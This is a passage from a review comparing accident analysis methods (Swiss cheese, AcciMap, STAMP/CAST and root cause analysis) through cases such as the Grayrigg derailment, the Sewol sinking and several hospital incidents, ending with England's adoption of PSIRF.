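| Information reaching managers | Not on the chart | Not on the chart | A required part of the analysis |
| Form of the result | One colour-coded chart | One chart | Several documents, some mostly text |
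| Time taken | About the same as the AcciMap | About the same as the ATSB model | About twice as long |

All three analyses trace the derailment to the way Network Rail managed maintenance, so the choice of method made little difference to the explanation in this case. This is unsurprising, since the official investigators had already traced it that far, and all three analyses relied on their report and could not go beyond it. For example, the STAMP analysis could not establish whether changes in Network Rail's organisation since 2002 had made an accident more likely.

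STAMP mainly adds attention to feedback. A chart of factors lists the false inspection record as one failure among others. A STAMP analyst treats it as information a manager relied on to judge the condition of the track, and asks how a record could show an inspection that nobody had done. An investigator using either of the other methods could ask the same question, but those methods don't require it. Underwood and Waterson think analysts using an AcciMap could address this by also drawing an ActorMap and a map of the information flows, but they estimate that this would take about as long as STAMP.

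Some evidence was also hard to classify under each method. Some factors did not fit any one level of the ATSB model. The official report often referred to Network Rail's management as a whole, which made it hard to choose an AcciMap level. In the STAMP analysis, it was sometimes hard to separate the reason for a decision from its context.

Underwood did the ATSB and STAMP analyses, and Waterson drew the AcciMap. They then reviewed each other's work and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Having the same person do two of the analyses is an improvement on the Moerdijk exercise, where every method had a different analyst. But what Underwood learned from one analysis could have helped him with the other, and the discussions probably made all three results more alike. Underwood and Waterson rated the reliability of STAMP and the ATSB model as moderate and that of the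 AcciMap as low. They based these ratings on the guidance available to users, without testing reliability, and they say that the evaluation is subjective.

### The argument over Swiss cheese

Critics of the Swiss cheese model, including Leveson, Sidney Dekker and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, say that it oversimplifies accidents by presenting them as a sequence. Its diagram shows an arrow passing through one slice after another, but not how the slices affect each other. Other researchers complain that the model does not explain what makes the holes line up. Another criticism is that analysts who apply the model too rigidly will blame senior management for everything and overlook what people at the front line did.

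Reason and two colleagues, including Hollnagel, defended the model in a 2006 paper. They wrote that it describes an unlikely combination of factors from different levels of a system, and that they had never intended the order of the slices to represent a chain of cause and effect. Later versions do not require an active failure by someone at the front line. Reason and his colleagues also thought it unfair to criticise the model for lacking detail, because it was never meant to be a detailed method of analysis. Others have built such methods on it, including the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System.

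Underwood and Waterson side mostly with defenders of the Swiss cheese model. The ATSB model let them examine the whole hierarchy, the relations between its parts and how it changed over time, which are the main things they expect of a systems analysis. They conclude that the Swiss cheese model remains viable and that the systems methods develop it further rather than break with it. They also point out that a hole in a slice and an unenforced safety constraint can describe the same thing.

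Using the ATSB model made this a favourable test of the Swiss cheese model. The ATSB had adapted the original considerably, with more room for technical problems and more neutral language, and it took the format of its chart from the AcciMap, so the similarity between the ATSB chart and the AcciMap is hardly surprising. The study shows that a researcher who already knows systems theory can do a systems analysis with an improved version of the model. An investigator who has only the Swiss cheese diagram to work from may do much worse. Underwood and Waterson warn that someone who keeps strictly to the ATSB format may leave out part of the system.

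Grayrigg also suits the model well. Bolts came loose, a man forgot a check and nobody at a meeting noticed, and each is easy to draw as a hole in a safeguard. The critics' objection has more force for the English chemical plant where the computer held back the cooling water, because every existing safeguard there worked as specified. An analyst could still draw a slice for the missing rule about water and catalyst, but would have to discover the rule first, and the model helps little with that. A comparison using an accident of that kind would have been a harder test.

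### Why investigators keep the older methods

Most investigators have not adopted the systems methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, Underwood (2013) looked for the reasons in the research literature and in interviews with 42 safety professionals. He found that researchers describe the systems approach inconsistently and often unclearly, and that users have limited guidance. He was also concerned about analyst bias and the lack of validation.

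Other reasons come from the demands of investigators' work. An investigator may be under commercial and legal pressure to explain an accident quickly, while an academic reanalysing a finished report can take as long as the method needs. Companies want to count causes across many accidents, which requires a fixed list of categories, and neither STAMP nor the AcciMap comes with a detailed one. Consultants also have to look credible to clients and may not want to try an unfamiliar method on a live case. The Swiss cheese model is also easy to remember, which helps when an investigator has to explain the findings to a board.

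These are good reasons for a busy investigator, but they concern convenience and cost more than accuracy. A quick method can be a poor choice if it leads a company to fix the wrong thing.

As part of Underwood's thesis, six trainee accident investigators took part in a simulated investigation and then used STAMP to analyse the evidence they had collected. The method did not meet their needs for ease of use or a clear picture of the accident, and Underwood expects it to struggle in industry unless that changes. *'Accident investigation in the wild'* (Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite, 2016) describes its trial of the method as small-scale. Six trainees are not a representative sample of the profession, and experienced users might have found STAMP easier.

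Researchers also often choose a method descended from the Swiss cheese model. In *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies*, Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues (2025) cite a 2019 review that counted 73 published analyses. Of these, 43 used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which is based on the Swiss cheese model, 20 used the AcciMap and six used CAST. Porter and colleagues, who were introducing their own method, call the leading methods difficult and complex to apply. They also note that, contrary to the general pattern, official investigators used an AcciMap for a 2012 pipe rupture at a Chevron refinery in Richmond, California. Three other researchers later applied STAMP to the same accident and judged it more comprehensive than the AcciMap for producing recommendations.

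### Four analyses of the Sewol

The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized on 16 April 2014 with 476 people on board. The accident killed 304 of them, mostly students on a school trip, according to *Report Reveals Technical and Human Failures in 2014 Sewol Ferry Disaster* (Schuler, 2025). The ship was heavily overloaded, and its owner had made it top-heavy by adding to the upper decks. It made a sharp turn, heeled over and did not recover.

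Several groups analysed the Sewol disaster separately. Lee, Moh and colleagues (2017) drew an AcciMap in *Applying the AcciMap methodology to investigate the tragic Sewol Ferry accident*, and Gyuchan Thomas Jun and Patrick Waterson helped to draw another. Kim, Nazir and Øvergård used STAMP in *A STAMP-based causal analysis of the Korean Sewol ferry accident*. Yisug Kwon applied CAST in a thesis and presented the work with Leveson in 2017 as *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea*.

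Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared two AcciMap studies of the Sewol sinking with two STAMP studies. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between the two STAMP studies and by 38% between the two AcciMap studies. The overlap between the methods was as low as 8%. Filho and colleagues call overlap within a method its reliability and overlap between methods its validity, so the 8% doesn't directly measure whether either method was right. None of the four studies used RCA, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

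To see how such a percentage is calculated, suppose that one analyst lists ten causes for a ferry accident, another lists eight, and a researcher judges that six causes appear on both lists. The lists then contain twelve different causes, six of them shared, so the overlap is 50%. Dividing by the eight causes on the shorter list instead gives 75%.

Matching the causes also takes judgement. The first analyst may have written "too much cargo" and the second "nobody weighed the trucks". If the researcher accepts these as the same cause, there are seven shared causes out of eleven, and the overlap rises from 50% to 64%. An earlier version of the Sewol comparison, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), reported 61% for STAMP and 31% for the AcciMap. The two methods rank in the same order in both versions, but the figures differ by up to seven points, which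 suggests that readers should treat them as approximate.

Causes are probably hardest to match across methods, because each method describes them differently. A STAMP analyst might write that the regulator believed the ship was stable, while an AcciMap analyst might write "poor inspection". Both could refer to the same inspection. A researcher who matches descriptions strictly would count two causes instead of one, so some of the gap between 8% and 100% may come from wording.

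The difference between the 65% and the 38% may mean that STAMP makes analysts more consistent. Filho and colleagues suggest this and attribute it to STAMP's more structured procedure. This is plausible, particularly since Waterson and colleagues found that users have adapted the AcciMap in many ways. Jun and Waterson had also worked on an AcciMap of the sinking, so they had no obvious reason to favour STAMP.

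But each figure comes from a single pair of studies, written by different people with their own training, sources, aims and level of detail. The two STAMP studies may have relied on the same official documents, or the AcciMap studies may have been written for different readers. An analyst who published later could also have read the earlier work. The researchers chose their own methods, and people who choose STAMP may already think alike. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would have to give many analysts the same file and either randomly assign each a method or have everyone use all of them, as a later experiment on a self-driving car accident did.

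The recommendations raise the same problem. According to the 2018 paper, the STAMP studies made a wider range of recommendations, at several levels, while the AcciMap studies concentrated on the system as a whole. Filho and colleagues present this as a difference between methods, but in the 2017 version they concluded that the recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. Four studies are too few to show which explanation is right.

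### Three teams and the wrong patient

In *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, Igene, Johnson and Long (2021) kept the method and evidence the same and varied only the analysts. They recruited fifteen patient-safety and risk staff from the Scottish health service who had experience with root cause analysis techniques but had never used the AcciMap. After an hour of training, three teams of five had two hours to analyse the same incident at an American hospital.

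A 67-year-old woman there had come in for a scan of the blood vessels in her brain. Staff confused her with a patient who had a similar name and began an invasive heart procedure on her. She had said she did not want it, and several people noticed that something was odd, but the procedure was well under way before a doctor checked her chart and stopped it. The teams received only a timeline, without the original analysis.

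| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal links | 15 | 31 | 21 |
| Factors at the level of staff and events | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Factors at the level of the hospital | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Only the link from the mistaken identity to the wrong procedure appeared on all three maps. The teams disagreed somewhat less than the totals suggest. Team A put the repeated failures to identify the patient into a single box, so it had fewer boxes to connect. Also, ten boxes allow 90 possible arrows, counting both directions, so two teams could agree about what happened and still draw different arrows.

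The maps differed most at the top, where the timeline had no evidence. One team wrote about the legal implications of consent, another about budgets, and a third about patients boarding from other hospitals. Two teams mentioned waiting times. The teams marked all of these as inferences, which may reflect the concerns of Scottish hospital staff more than conditions at the American hospital.

Each team recommended two or three measures, but no measure appeared on all three lists. Two teams wanted safety briefings, two wanted a better consent process and two wanted changes to the computer systems. An outside reviewer's first recommendation was to review the hospital's policy on identifying patients and train staff in it. None of the teams proposed this, even though mistaken identity was the only cause all three had linked to the outcome. Team A suggested a pause before surgery, though, which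 could include an identity check. All three teams followed guidelines that end with a step for writing safety recommendations, so a missing instruction does not explain the omission.

The participants were beginners with limited time, and experienced analysts with more time might have agreed more. No team used RCA for comparison, so the study can't show whether RCA would have produced more consistent results. Some participants still reverted to the "five whys" during the exercise, and several said afterwards that they would want to use the AcciMap together with timelines and fishbone diagrams.

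### Disagreement and error

Two analyses can overlap very little even if both are correct. Suppose an accident has 100 real contributing factors, and two careful analysts each find 20 of them at random. On average, they will share four of the 36 different factors they find between them, an overlap of 11%. This could be roughly what happened with the Sewol, where a STAMP analyst looking for poor feedback and an AcciMap analyst looking for influential decisions would each notice things that the other missed.

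This is the best argument for calling the analyses complementary, but a ferry company that paid for only one of them would identify only about a fifth of the causes, and which causes it identified would depend on the analyst it chose.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) warns against combining several analyses made with unreliable methods, because the combined list will contain more real causes but also more false ones. If each analyst in the example had added ten guesses, the combined list would have had up to twenty of them, and the overlap would have been even lower. The overlap percentage doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from omissions and how much from guesses.

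Agreement between analyses can also be misleading, as with the Sewol's sharp turn. The Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal concluded that a valve in the steering system had failed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules that Sewol Sinking Started with a Steering Failure*. Baird Maritime's *South Korean investigators cite stability and steering issues in Sewol ferry tragedy* reports that the tribunal attributed the turn to that fault and not to the person at the helm. A 2018 investigation had found the stuck valve after salvagers raised the wreck, but Filho and colleagues had already presented their first comparison by then. If two earlier analysts had both blamed the helmsman, they would have agreed on that point and both been wrong. For the same reason, Kwon overclaimed by writing that CAST had identified "a complete set of systemic causal factors". The analysis may well have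 been broader than the official Korean reports of the time, but nobody could know that it was complete.

A standard list of categories would probably make analysts agree more. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, in *The big picture on accident causation*, recommend that future AcciMap analysts use the classification scheme they developed from earlier studies. This would stop two people from describing the same cause in different words and let companies count causes across accidents. Analysts who were guessing would also agree more often, because they would be choosing from the same list.

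The disputed factors are more informative than the percentage. An investigator can look in records and interviews for evidence of each cause that only one analyst named. At Grayrigg, someone could check the shortage of inspection time against rosters and track-access schedules. Checking the hospital teams' boxes about budgets and waiting times would require access to the American hospital's accounts and staff.

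## An insulin overdose and heart surgery: direct comparisons with root cause analysis

The comparisons of the Grayrigg and Sewol accidents left out root cause analysis (RCA), but many hospitals already investigate incidents with it, so researchers can apply a second method to the same event. *Integrating Systemic Accident Analysis into Patient Safety Incident Investigation Practices*, by Canham, Jun and colleagues, does this for an insulin overdose in the UK.

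### One hundred units instead of ten

A patient who had fallen at home came to the emergency department of a 900-bed hospital and was found to have high blood sugar. A diabetes specialist nurse recommended 10 units a day of "insulin glargine U100". Glargine is a long-acting insulin, and U100 is its strength, 100 units per millilitre. A doctor misread the handwritten recommendation and prescribed 100 units a day. Ward nurses gave that dose twice. The patient then moved to a ward run by a different healthcare provider, where a nurse gave a third overdose before an advanced nurse practitioner noticed the mistake.

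The hospital investigated with a short form of RCA meant for incidents that cause no more than moderate harm. Canham and colleagues then reanalysed the case with STAMP, following the CAST steps. Two researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and organisations, drafted a control structure from the RCA report. They took it to two workshops with healthcare staff, managers and patient representatives.

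| | Hospital's RCA | STAMP reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People | An assistant chief nurse, two patient safety coordinators and seven clinical staff | Human factors researchers and 21 healthcare participants, three of them from the RCA team |
| Evidence | Interviews, written statements, patient records, the incident form and procedures | The RCA report and the workshop discussions |
| Main tools | Timeline, fishbone diagram and a decision tree for judging blame | Control structure |
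| Main explanation | The doctor's prescribing error, and the nurses' failure to question the dose | Poor communication and missing feedback among the people handling the prescription |
| Recommendations | 4 | 12 |
| Time | Not recorded | 26 hours |

### The doctor's control loop

In the STAMP analysis, the doctor is a controller responsible for prescribing the correct dose. The control action was the prescription, which the doctor based on an unclear note from the specialist nurse. The doctor believed that the prescription matched the patient's needs, and two kinds of feedback that could have corrected this belief were missing. No immediate prompt helped the doctor spot the error, and the doctor and the specialist nurse did not check the prescription with each other. The nurse assumed that the doctor had read the note correctly and heard nothing to the contrary.

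The ward nurses noticed that the dose was large, but they had seen large doses before and discussed it only among themselves. The ward kept its own stock of the insulin, and the pharmacy did not compare the prescription with the patient's notes. A pharmacy check before discharge also missed the error. By the time the patient reached the second provider, the discharge papers and the record of two earlier doses seemed to support 100 units independently, but both came from the same misreading.

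The RCA team had found most of this. Its report covered the unclear note, the missing cross-check, the ward stock, the missed pharmacy check and how the earlier doses had reassured the last nurse. It also listed factors missing from the published STAMP findings. For example, the doctor was working away from their usual ward, and steroids had raised the patient's blood sugar.

Besides producing a longer list of causes, the STAMP analysis showed what each person believed and which message could have changed that belief. It also led the group to ask how the hospital designed, tested and approved its forms, and why it split information for the doctor between paper and a computer.

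### Four kinds of unsafe control action

The four kinds of unsafe control action from STPA also apply to past accidents, and the insulin case has examples of three.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a control action that is needed | The ward nurses do not query the dose with the specialist nurse or a senior colleague |
| Someone gives an unsafe control action | The doctor prescribes 100 units |
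| The control action comes too early or too late | The hospital updates an outdated assessment form only after the overdose |
| The control action stops too soon or lasts too long | No example in this case; a doctor might leave a patient on extra insulin after stopping the steroids that made it necessary |

The categories prompt analysts to look beyond the obvious wrong act. Someone who thinks only about the bad prescription may overlook the nurses' silence, which was a separate missed chance to stop the overdose. But the boundaries between categories are loose. Canham and colleagues describe the doctor's part as an unsafe prescription in one place and as a failure to question the dose in another, so analysts who count unsafe control actions could get different totals from the same facts.

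### Four recommendations and twelve

The RCA team recommended that staff reflect on the incident, that all doctors and nurses complete online training in insulin safety, and that the hospital introduce a new diabetes assessment form and carry out its insulin safety strategy. Work on the form and the strategy had begun before the overdose.

The STAMP group also recommended the new form. The group's best addition was to train diabetes specialist nurses to prescribe insulin when they assess a patient, which would remove the step in which one person has to read another's handwriting. The group also proposed that a specialist nurse check on the patient after the insulin is given, that the hospital change how it designs and reviews its forms, and that someone tell the manufacturer about the problem with the drug's name.

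Some of the twelve recommendations are no stronger than the RCA team's. One is for the hospital to make sure staff understand their duty to check prescriptions, and another is for ward managers to keep reminding nurses to query doses. The group identified the lack of an immediate prompt as a flaw, but its published recommendations do not include an automatic warning for unusually high doses.

The difference between the two lists seems to have arisen late in the RCA. Its team knew that the note was unclear, that the drug came in several strengths and that the ward did not use electronic prescribing. All of these suggest design changes, but the team's new proposals were reflection and training. A better way of turning findings into recommendations might therefore have removed much of the difference, even if the team had kept its fishbone diagram.

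### Method, expertise and time

The STAMP group had several advantages besides its method. It started with a finished investigation, so it could keep the useful parts of the RCA and spend its time on the gaps. It had human factors experts, whereas the RCA team had only clinical and patient safety staff, who usually investigate alongside their normal work. It also brought in 18 people who had not worked on the RCA and spent another 26 hours on the case.

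Any of these could have produced more recommendations. Canham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate STAMP's effect from that of the experts who led the workshops. AHRQ PSNet's *Integrating systemic accident analysis into patient safety incident investigation practices* (2018), a short summary for clinicians, repeats the finding about recommendations without this warning.

A useful control would have been a second group of the same size, with similar experts, the same RCA report and another 26 hours, but using a fishbone diagram instead of the control structure. If that group had also suggested letting specialist nurses prescribe, the extra attention would explain the suggestion. Wong and Pawlicki would go further and have several trained teams use each technique, all with enough time and the same opportunities to gather facts.

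All four people at the second workshop, including the three from the RCA team, found the approach useful and said they would make additional recommendations because of it. One had previously felt that their own team was to blame, even though the RCA had cleared the individuals involved. But all four also said they would need more experience and expert help to use STAMP again. They gave these opinions at the end of a workshop run by the researchers, which may have made their answers more positive. Canham and colleagues concluded that facilitators should concentrate on the main ideas of the systems approach and spend less time on the details of STAMP.

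### Thirty events in heart surgery

The other well-known hospital comparison has a much weaker link to RCA. In *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events*, Samost, Dekker and colleagues (2016) set out to demonstrate CAST as a more powerful alternative to the event-chain models behind RCA, using thirty adverse events in heart surgery at a large medical centre. Leveson, who created CAST, was one of the five authors. Raman, Leveson and colleagues describe the events more fully in *When a checklist is not enough*, published the same year.

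The thirty events occurred in 380 complex operations at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago between November 2011 and November 2013. The definition of an event included anything that delayed an operation. Nine events involved broken or wrongly handled equipment, eight missing instruments, four missing drugs and three missing heart-valve implants. In another four, a relief nurse did not know enough about heart surgery. Raman and colleagues give outcomes for only 26 of the events. Two patients died, and sixteen spent longer under anaesthetic. In all thirty cases, the nursing staff had recorded that the team completed the safety checklist before surgery.

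Three patients went into the operating theatre without the drugs that stop the body from rejecting a transplanted heart. The safety constraint was that patients must receive these drugs before a transplant. In the control structure, the attending surgeon and a junior surgeon could order drugs. Intensive care nurses gave some drugs about an hour before surgery, and the anaesthetist gave others in theatre.

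Doctors had ordered the anti-rejection drugs the night before, in a set of instructions meant for different people at different times. The hospital had only recently restarted heart transplants. The intensive care nurses had not given these drugs before and probably did not realise that giving them was their job. The pharmacy that dispensed them after hours was some distance away. To find out whether a patient had received a drug, staff had to compare the orders with a record on a separate screen, and nothing alerted the surgeons to an order that nobody had carried out. The checklist had a question about antibiotics but none about anti-rejection drugs.

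The relief nurses show how CAST can lead an analyst to senior management. Hospital policy did not allow nurses without training in heart surgery to work in those theatres, even as relief. But senior managers kept telling nurse managers that overtime was putting them over budget. A nurse manager with no trained nurse available had to break the policy or use more overtime. The same problem occurred four times with four different nurses, which is good evidence that the cause was not one nurse's lack of skill.

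### A comparison without a second investigation

Samost and colleagues compared their findings with lessons that "can be derived from the typical root cause analysis techniques used today". That is a much weaker baseline than a completed RCA of the same events, because whoever makes the comparison must decide what a typical RCA team would have missed. Raman and colleagues report no RCA findings for the thirty events. They also note that staff seldom filled in the hospital's forms for reporting unexpected occurrences, so many of the events may never have been formally investigated.

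Raman and colleagues describe RCA as a method that "analyzes mistakes people make without going further". This description fits some hospital practice, but not the procedure the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has set for its hospitals. A good RCA team could well have found the separate screens and the overtime policy.

The CAST analyses produced an average of 3.9 recommendations per event. Using a scale from the VA's guide to RCA, Raman and colleagues rated 35% of their own recommendations as stronger, 27.5% as intermediate and 37.5% as weaker. The stronger ones included asking senior management to make safety a top priority and pressing manufacturers for equipment that is easier to use. Both would matter if they happened, but a hospital can't easily check whether safety has become a top priority or make manufacturers change their equipment.

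The hospital had made four changes by the time of the paper. It wrote a special checklist for complex heart surgery, introduced a cross-check of drugs before operations, had staff check with the nurses which implants might be needed, and made sure special equipment was available. These are sensible, but most are extra checks, and the VA scale rates double checks as weak. None of the published changes resolves the conflict between safe staffing and the overtime budget, which was the most systemic finding.

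Samost and Leveson carried out the CAST analyses themselves, and no independent team repeated them. Samost's 2015 thesis, *A systems approach to patient safety*, includes analyses of accidents in heart surgery. Samost calls the work a proof of concept, which is a fairer description than "a more powerful alternative", and leaves direct comparisons with other techniques to later researchers.

### A low cortisol result

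O'Neil (2014), in *Application of CAST to hospital adverse events*, had already compared the methods more directly by setting a CAST analysis beside an RCA that the VA had carried out independently on the same case. The CAST analysis identified a broader set of causes and more improvements. This tested CAST against a good version of RCA, but the accident was a realistic fiction that the VA had written for training, so an analyst could not interview anyone or check whether an additional cause was real.

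*Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event* (Thomas, Harrington and Leveson, 2026) compares CAST with a real RCA, in a project sponsored by the US Food and Drug Administration. A patient being treated for breast cancer had several tests before surgery. One showed a critically low level of the hormone cortisol, a sign that the adrenal glands were not working properly. The clinician who saw the patient before surgery missed the result, and so did the staff at an urgent care centre. About ten days later, when the patient's symptoms had worsened, a local cardiologist noticed it and sent the patient to an emergency department. The patient recovered and had the operation.

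The hospital's RCA team concluded that the first clinician had rushed and lacked expertise in reading cortisol levels. It recommended reminding such clinicians to review results carefully. The hospital also changed its software to mark abnormal cortisol results.

Thomas and colleagues asked why the result had looked normal. The software usually showed abnormal results in red and normal ones in black, but the laboratory had not set up a warning for cortisol, so cortisol results always appeared in black. Black could mean that a result was normal or that the software had not checked it. The normal range was in a hidden note, and neither of the main screens showed when the sample had been taken, which matters because cortisol levels change during the day. The clinician also had consecutive thirty-minute appointments with no time set aside for reading results.

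The hospital's software change was imperfect because it applied the morning range of 5 to 25 to every sample, although the afternoon range was 3 to 12. The software would therefore mark a normal afternoon result of 4 as too low and show a high afternoon result of 20 as normal. Thomas and colleagues recommended separate morning and afternoon tests, and different colours for normal and unchecked results. The hospital's simpler change would still have helped this patient, whose level of 0.5 was far below both ranges.

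The study's best evidence came from checking other tests. Staff believed that nearly all common laboratory tests had working warnings, but a script written for Thomas and colleagues showed that the warnings were effectively disabled for 15% of them. This endangered other patients, and nobody at the hospital had been responsible for looking for the problem. An RCA team could have run the same check, but it had little reason to because its explanation was a rushed clinician.

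The oncologist and the surgeon were unavailable for interview, so the statements in the analysis about what they may have believed are guesses. Thomas and colleagues also chose a case that already had an RCA and then did about twenty interviews of their own, so like Canham and colleagues, they had the advantage of going second. Two of them are leading developers of the method. The team considered this RCA better than many they had seen in healthcare, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but it is still only one case.

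### What an analysis costs

The insulin study took up more of the health service's time than the 26 hours reported. That figure covers preparation, two workshops and writing up, but counts each workshop hour once, regardless of how many people attended. Eighteen participants spent three hours at the first workshop and four spent two hours at the second, a total of 62 hours. Canham and colleagues also found it hard to get the right people together in one room.

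Thomas and colleagues needed about twenty hours of interviews and ten hours of analysis, excluding work on a full research report. They expect hospital staff to need much less time because staff already know how their hospital works. But a hospital that spent thirty hours on each of 200 incidents a year would need three or four full-time analysts.

Training can reduce the need for outside experts. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, prepared templates and a course for a hospital safety team, which then analysed an incident without an expert's guidance. The team learned more than it had with the conventional technique, and its work was at least comparable to CAST analyses by other beginners who had spent more time. This suggests that an expert does not have to be present, although an expert had designed the materials. The team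 members did not become much more confident in their ability. Only one team took part, and Leveson was one of Wong's supervisors and also supervised O'Neil and Samost.

A hospital can also limit the work. Wong and Pawlicki point out that most of the frequent incidents in radiotherapy have little or no effect on a patient, and that a CAST analysis of only two levels near the front line has produced useful findings. Canham and colleagues suggest using RCA for the first response and then analysing batches of similar incidents with one control structure, as the heart surgery researchers did. This seems the best use of a slow method, because the hospital has to build the control structure only once, and four untrained relief nurses are better evidence of a staffing problem than one.

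### Whether patients are safer

The insulin and heart surgery researchers measured findings and recommendations, but not whether fewer patients came to harm afterwards. Canham and colleagues could not follow their recommendations through to any changes in the hospital, and Raman and colleagues reported only a plan to repeat their study over two years.

The history of the surgical checklist shows that a recommendation can look strong and have good early evidence behind it without protecting patients in ordinary use. Raman and colleagues cite an early study in which deaths fell by 35% after hospitals introduced a simple checklist. When Ontario later required checklists in all its hospitals, researchers found no fall in deaths or complications. Another group watched operations and found that staff completed the checklist less than 10% of the time, even where the records showed full compliance.

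Hospitals could test CAST recommendations more easily than airlines or chemical plants could, because errors are more common in hospitals. Canham and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 1.5% of UK hospital prescriptions may contain a mistake. A health service could let specialist nurses prescribe insulin in some hospitals first and compare the rate of wrong doses there with the rate in other hospitals.

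The heart surgery unit would have a harder time showing improvement. If adverse events fell from 30 to 20 in another 380 operations, the difference could easily be due to chance, and two deaths are too few to show a trend. One recommendation was a better system for reporting incidents. If it worked, staff would report more events, which could make the unit look more dangerous even while it was becoming safer.

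## The English health service replaces root cause analysis

For years the National Health Service (NHS) in England recommended root cause analysis (RCA) for its most serious incidents. In 2022 it published a new policy of using systems-based methods instead, which hospitals, ambulance services and mental health providers across the country have had to adopt. The published comparison of investigations before and after the change covers only fourteen reports from one organisation.

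### From one framework to the next

NHS England's *Serious Incident framework*, last revised in March 2015, required providers to decide whether an event was a "Serious Incident" and, if it was, to investigate it, originally within 60 working days. NHS England lifted this deadline at the start of the pandemic and did not bring it back. According to *How were patient safety incidents responded to*, a review of practice before the change, the framework was an attempt to shrink the "industry" that had grown up around incidents, but complaints about that industry continued.

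In 2015 and 2016 a parliamentary committee, the health service ombudsman and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, all criticised how the NHS investigated incidents and learned from them. According to the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF), NHS England consulted on a replacement framework in 2018 and published a trial version in March 2020, which 17 providers tested for two years. It published the final PSIRF in August 2022. Providers had until autumn 2023 to move to it and had to keep using the old framework until then.

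General practices do not usually have to adopt PSIRF. Beaumont (2026), who directs investigation services at a private company, writes in *PSIRF not a ‘one-size-fits-all’ approach* that more than 200 were trying it by July 2026 and that more will join in 2027.

PSIRF abolishes the category of Serious Incident. Providers must still investigate some events, such as deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. For most others, each provider publishes a plan and decides for itself how to respond. If a hospital already understands why patients fall on its wards, is working on the causes and is checking whether its measures help, it can record another fall and talk to those affected without investigating it. NHS England also tells investigators not to assign blame or decide whether harm was preventable, and leaves those questions to coroners, employers, professional regulators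 and the police. Leveson makes much the same distinction between learning from an accident and deciding who is accountable for it.

### SEIPS

PSIRF endorses a model called SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) lists its six groups of factors: the people, their tasks, their tools and technology, the internal environment, the organisation and the external environment. If a nurse labels a blood sample with the wrong patient's name, an investigator using SEIPS might find that she was tired and looking after two bays at once, that the only working label printer was down the corridor, and that the hospital had put off replacing the others. The investigator then asks how these conditions combined.

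SEIPS has neither CAST's questions about control and feedback nor the AcciMap's levels of decision-makers. The English reform therefore tests systems-based investigation in general, and its success or failure will be weak evidence about STAMP or the AcciMap.

Providers may use equivalent methods, so a hospital with the time and expertise could choose CAST. In *It's time to step it up*, published the same month as the trial version, Wiig, Braithwaite and Clay-Williams (2020) urged healthcare investigators to try methods from safety science. They recommended the AcciMap and cited the STAMP analysis of the insulin overdose as a good example.

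It is not clear how often England's national investigators use such methods, if at all, though they might be expected to use them first, since they are specialists and take on far fewer cases. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) write in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* that healthcare agencies use the AcciMap, but do not name the agencies. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), the national investigator, runs a course in SEIPS (described in its *Further learning*). It has also used PSIRF's own tools in investigations meant as models for hospitals.

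### The record of root cause analysis

Much of the evidence against RCA concerns the solutions its teams propose. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 RCAs that an American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. In 106 of them the team proposed solutions, an average of 4.7 each. (The paper gives the total as 731 in its summary and 499 in its results, but only 499 fits the average.) Training made up 20% of the solutions, changes to a process 19.6% and reminders of existing policy 15.2%. After staff left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". It attributed the event partly to human error and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

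Over the eight years, staff continued to leave objects inside patients, although the hospital carried out an RCA each time. Medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body also recurred. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions. They may be right, but the recurrences alone don't show it. The hospital performed 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects its staff would have left behind without the RCAs. The study also covers the solutions that teams proposed, which hospitals don't always carry out.

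*The problem with root cause analysis* describes eight problems, most of which concern how hospitals use the technique. Local staff investigate incidents, whereas aviation would send trained investigators. Deadlines encourage teams to treat the finished report as the goal. Teams may stop at a cause that suits everyone, and they miss patterns because they study one incident at a time. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%. The paper still calls root cause analysis promising. A hospital that replaced its fishbone diagrams with SEIPS but kept the same staff, deadlines and budget would still have most of these problems.

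RCA seems least suited to mental health care. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of the literature on community services, reports that investigators in mental health rarely find a root cause, and that critics consider RCA a poor fit for rare and complex events such as suicide. The review also found that writers had praised RCA as a systematic approach that need not threaten staff.

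The evidence for RCA is more favourable in infection control. The UK required clinical teams to carry out an RCA whenever a patient receiving healthcare caught a bloodstream infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes this as a cornerstone of the country's successful effort against MRSA. The RCAs were only one part of that effort, so their contribution is uncertain. The conditions were also favourable, because every case involved the same microbe and hospitals could count infections to check whether their measures worked. A hospital tried to copy the scheme in 2010, but its clinical teams produced no RCAs until its infection control specialists took over.

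Peerally and Dixon-Woods write in *Root cause analysis gone wrong* that it remains unclear whether RCA improves patient safety. That seems a fair summary, and it means the NHS dropped RCA without proof that it had failed or that its replacement would do better.

### Seven reports of each kind

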